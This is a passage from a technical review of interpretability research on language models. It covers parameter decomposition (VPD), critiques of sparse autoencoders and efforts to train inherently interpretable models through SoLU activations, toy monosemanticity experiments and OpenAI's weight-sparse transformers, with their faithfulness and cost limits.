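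Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, which Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the recent work, compares to a program's source code. In this analogy, activations are the values of the program's variables while it runs. The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, found known mechanisms in toy networks, but according to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, scaling it to other models remained a challenge. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied an adversarial version, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

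VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces,

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ.

Piece i reads the direction vᵢ and writes the direction uᵢ, and Δ is what the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than dimensions, so the method can handle superposition. A second network estimates each piece's importance for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training is designed to keep the number of important pieces as small as possible.

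A piece with an importance of 0 should make no difference on that token, so VPD multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 and checks that the model's predictions stay the same. Sometimes it chooses the multipliers at random, and sometimes it runs an adversarial search for the combination that changes the predictions most. The predictions should stay the same under any combination, which is a much stricter requirement than staying the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed together.

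This requirement discourages the tiling that dictionary learning allows. Suppose a weight matrix copies every activation in a plane unchanged, and a decomposition replaces it with eight pieces whose directions are evenly spaced over a half circle. The nearest piece alone reproduces 98.7% of an activation's energy on average, the same as the sixteen-atom dictionary in the first section. But if all eight pieces are switched on, the output is four times too large. SAE training has no such constraint, because inactive atoms add nothing to the reconstruction.

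Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by varying the number of available pieces over an eightfold range. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces throughout, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. In the main decomposition, about 205 of nearly 10,000 active pieces were important on an average token.

The pieces can also describe computations that span several of the model's components. In one layer, a pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens through several attention heads, and removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also altered a single piece by hand to change how the model predicted emoticons.

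The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces and without Δ. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
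| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The sparse versions therefore lose a lot of the model's performance, as SAEs do. The 10% figure for the GPT-4 SAE isn't directly comparable, because that SAE covered one layer of a far larger model.

VPD reconstructed the model's behaviour better than transcoders of similar sparsity when each method used its standard training objective, but not when Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods matching objectives. They report that the transcoders still overfitted to whichever objective they were trained on, so they did worse when judged by another, while VPD did not overfit in this way. This overfitting differs from the three kinds in the first section because the mismatch is between two tests of the same model, not between old and new data.

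The adversarial test had mixed results. The divergence from the model's original predictions was 0.83 when the search for a damaging combination ran for 20 steps, and 40.2 when it ran for 320. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, because a long enough search can exploit tiny effects that hardly ever matter, but they expected more robustness than they achieved. They also saw signs that some pieces had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the incoming activation was positive or negative along the direction the piece reads.

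Scale is another weakness. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, says that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and work poorly for editing. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, use less computation by looking only for the pieces that process chosen inputs, such as code for styling web pages, and leaving everything else to one catch-all piece. This makes the method more practical, but it no longer completely describes the network.

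Parameter decomposition also depends on the data. VPD tests whether a piece matters by running the model on text, so it may miss a mechanism that the text never triggers. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter also expected the method to struggle with circuits that are active on every token, since one is never active without the others in the data.

### What interventions can settle

The simplest defence of SAEs is that, whatever the training objective, researchers can check an atom by changing it inside the model. Several results described earlier pass this test, including the Arabic script atom in Anthropic's model and the edits to facts about cities. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted that their post contained no knockdown argument, and said this was why its title has "may be" instead of "is".

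How much an intervention shows depends on what it changes. In the absolute-value example, removing the atom for positive numbers changes the output from 3 to 0, which shows that the model needs something along that direction. Replacing it with the atom for negative numbers at the same strength leaves the output at 3, which shows that the model ignores the sign, a fact that removal doesn't reveal. The city edits, which also check for side effects, are stronger evidence than removal alone.

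An atom can also be useful without being one of the model's own units. One reader of the post argued that a researcher can still learn from atoms for "red square" and "red circle" that the model represents red things, and could learn how it uses red from their combined effects. Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same could be said of individual neurons, which together also contain all the information in an activation. They argued that if a researcher has to study later layers to assemble the real features, decomposing one layer alone hasn't found them. The reader replied that interpretable concepts are a much better starting point than neurons, even if the model divides them up differently.

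Both positions are reasonable because they concern different goals. An SAE can still be useful for finding concepts or changing a model's behaviour. But if it was trained only on reconstruction, low error and readable atoms cannot show that it has identified the model's units of computation.

End-to-end SAEs and transcoders avoid part of this criticism, but they can still learn sparse combinations instead of the features the model uses. Bushnaq's animal example applies more broadly, to any method that represents an activation as a single sum of atoms, whatever the training objective. Parameter decomposition could in principle find both the circuits that read animals and those that read attributes. Nobody has yet shown that it does so in a large language model, where it would also have to separate thousands of previously unidentified circuits.

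## Attempts to train models that need no dictionary, 2022–2026

Dictionary learning and parameter decomposition both start from a trained model and try to separate what training has mixed together. The alternative, one of the three strategies in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is to train a model whose neurons people can interpret directly. Such a model would need no dictionary, so dictionary overfitting would no longer matter.

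### An activation function that favours single neurons

Anthropic had already tried this three months before that paper appeared. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers, which turns each neuron's input into its output. A ReLU treats every neuron separately. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

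The softmax gives each neuron a positive share of a total of 1, and the largest inputs get most of it. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU also favours features represented by one neuron. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length, but SoLU preserves 71% of the length of the first and only 25% of the second.

SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much clearer, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored normal performance. In blinded experiments on models with both, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. The gain was smaller in the largest models.

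The LayerNorm may have restored performance partly by undoing what SoLU does. If SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again for the next layer. Researchers look at the activations before the LayerNorm, where the feature still seems negligible. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and empirical evidence that SoLU hides some features this way. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more neurons. It is less helpful for anyone who wants a complete list of features, since the hidden ones become harder to notice.

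### Equally good solutions in toy networks

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that models don't always need polysemantic neurons, although the drop in performance with SoLU had suggested that they do. They compressed 512 artificial features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 dimensions, then trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features.

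Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly polysemantic neurons and others had many monosemantic ones. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its responses to individual features. At the highest learning rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic neuron. This fits Lecomte and colleagues' finding that neurons can become polysemantic by accident.

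The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, so only a strong match could activate them. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1, so that no neuron was active, and slowly raised them towards zero until learning began. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, with no increase in loss. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, roughly one per input dimension, and mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output.

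These networks had twice as many neurons as features. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others. If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models have more features than neurons and are in this less favourable position. Adding neurons to a fully connected layer also takes more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but even modest sparsity increased the loss considerably.

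### Anthropic's counterexample

By October 2023, Anthropic had given up on this strategy. Bricken and colleagues had trained models with sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminates superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

They explain why using a model with one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

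If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and has no loss on it. When the neuron is off, the model must divide its prediction equally among three tokens, for a loss of ln 3. The average is

¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two equally likely tokens, and the loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In this example, the cross-entropy loss is ln 4 minus the information the neuron provides about the feature. An on-off signal provides the most information when it is on half the time, so the loss is lowest when the neuron splits the features evenly, regardless of which features are on each side.

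Squared error gives a different result. Suppose the model must output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and its best guess is again the average over the remaining possibilities.

| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under squared error, a group of m features that the model can't tell apart contributes m − 1 to the total error over the four inputs. Any division into two groups therefore gives a total error of 2, or an average of 0.5 per input. The tie disappears if the features differ in importance. If the correct output for A is 2 instead of 1, the average error is still 0.5 when the neuron fires only for A, but it is 0.875 when the neuron fires for A and B.

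Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy networks on squared error, which may be one reason monosemantic solutions did so well. SAEs also use squared error, so Bricken and colleagues could reject sparse training for language models and still use sparsity in a dictionary.

### From one neuron to a language model

Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make language models fully monosemantic. The example supports part of this conclusion. Its result depends on a shortage of neurons, since three on-off neurons, one each for A, B and C, would predict every token perfectly. But language models probably have such a shortage, and rare features strengthen the incentive for a neuron to fire for several features. With 1,000 equally common features, each followed by its own token, a neuron that fires for one feature reduces the loss by 0.008. A neuron that fires for two reduces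 it by 0.014, and the reduction keeps growing until the neuron fires for 500.

Allowing the neuron more than two levels of activity doesn't help either. It could respond to A, B, C and D at four different strengths, and the model could learn to convert each strength into the right token. The loss would then be close to zero even though a single neuron responds to all four.

The example does less to explain why a neuron would combine unrelated features. All four features predict different tokens, so A and B are no better a pair than A and C. In real text, some features predict similar tokens. If A and B were both followed by one token and C and D by another, a neuron for A and B would reduce the loss to zero, while one for A and C would be useless. Cross-entropy could therefore produce neurons for broad but interpretable categories. Bricken and colleagues' trained models are better evidence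 that the neurons were hard to interpret, but the paper describes those experiments in only a few sentences.

The argument also leaves out any penalty for adding connections. In the example, a neuron can respond to a second feature without one, but this may not be true in every architecture.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited a model's connections instead of its activity. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually reduced the number kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

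Training determined these connections, whereas Jermyn and colleagues' were random. The model could also be made wider without increasing the number of non-zero weights.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They call this part a circuit. Its nodes include individual neurons and attention channels, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. They used an optimiser to choose which nodes to delete, and fixed each deleted node at its average value over the training text. The score was the average number of edges needed to reach a given accuracy, and lower was better.

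Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher might have found it without knowing the task.

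The circuit that counts nested brackets detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, even with no nodes deleted. This correct prediction about the whole model is stronger evidence than a small circuit performing well on its own. Ordinary models of similar ability also closed long nested lists incorrectly.

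### Scarce connections and the 2023 objection

The 2023 objection was about activation sparsity, which limits how many neurons are active, whereas weight sparsity mainly limits how neurons are connected. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* makes the same distinction.

This difference can reverse the result of the one-neuron example. Suppose the number of neurons is unlimited but the model has only four weights, and each feature that a neuron handles needs one incoming and one outgoing weight. A single neuron for A and B uses all four weights and gives a loss of 0.69. Two neurons, one for A and one for B, also use four weights but reduce the loss to ½ ln 2, or 0.35, so cross-entropy now favours monosemantic neurons.

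The advantage depends on having plenty of neurons and on each extra feature needing its own weights. Two features that share most of their inputs might still need fewer weights if handled together.

Gao and colleagues' models, trained on cross-entropy, only partly avoid the problem. Some nodes had a single meaning across the whole training text, but others did not, and complex tasks still involved concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while large SAEs have millions of atoms.

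Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each node location to be non-zero, so the models don't test weight sparsity alone. This limit improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but stricter limits made it worse. Sparse weights therefore weaken Anthropic's objection, but these models don't refute its conclusion about fully monosemantic language models.

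### Circuits created by pruning

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and again usually found smaller circuits in the sparse ones. But pruning, the procedure that deletes nodes, also found circuits for a task the model had no reason to have learned. The circuit had to predict "is" after sentence openings that contained a male name and "when" after those that contained a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she". Choosing which nodes to delete can therefore act as a kind of training.

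Pruning can also overfit to the prompts. Drori used openings such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability, although the full model gave it an average of 0.81. Testing on new prompts with opposite-gender names would not have revealed the problem.

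Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so the failures may be less common in the OpenAI circuits. Drori thinks using averages might be more faithful, but it produced circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, but they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass stricter tests. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended deleting random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unimportant nodes, which is similar to the test used in VPD.

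Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not reject sparse training itself. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison of circuit sizes with a more faithful method.

### Testing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without using circuits or hand-written tasks. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

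To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. A rule that applied to more than half of all tokens didn't count.

The explanations could overfit too, because the language model wrote and selected them using one sample of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best rule for each weight on new samples. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. A weight counts in the last column only if its rule had a reliably high average over ten new samples.

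| Model | Original sample | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Nearly all the apparent successes in Pythia-70M disappeared, so testing only on the original sample would have been very misleading. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model had about six times as many explained weights as the other.

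Still, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. The paper's abstract gives a higher share explained, 12 to 31%. Some of the weights without a rule may have had effects too small to measure, or a role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. The rules also describe only when a weight matters and don't explain what it does.

### The cost and the link to ordinary models

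Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect that better software would help, but not enough for sparse models to match frontier models. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

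Part of the difference may come from superposition. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that an ordinary MLP layer with d dimensions can compute with up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is roughly four million features for a layer with 2,048 dimensions. A model without superposition would lack that capacity. But the evidence on whether monosemantic neurons harm performance is mixed, and the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites studies on both sides.

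Later work has also used small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers its models as a testbed for interpretability methods, but they have five layers and 256 dimensions and were trained on simple children's stories. The paper acknowledges that this limits how abstract their features can be.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model and added "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each stage. Training required the predictions to stay close to the ordinary model's when a computation started in one model and finished in the other. They then changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to translate the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.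 A similar edit, meant to make a line of code end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

These are two hand-picked examples, and training had already forced the models to match at each bridge. The edits show that the translated directions affect the ordinary model's output, but that model might still compute the answer differently from the sparse one. Gao and colleagues also note that each bridge has the form of a sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's activations as its code. Applying the method to an existing model therefore brings back a dictionary, but this dictionary must also fit the sparse model's computations.

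Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features. If this holds up, researchers could trace some circuits without a dictionary or a specially trained model. However, a circuit can involve few neurons even if each of them also responds to unrelated things in other texts.
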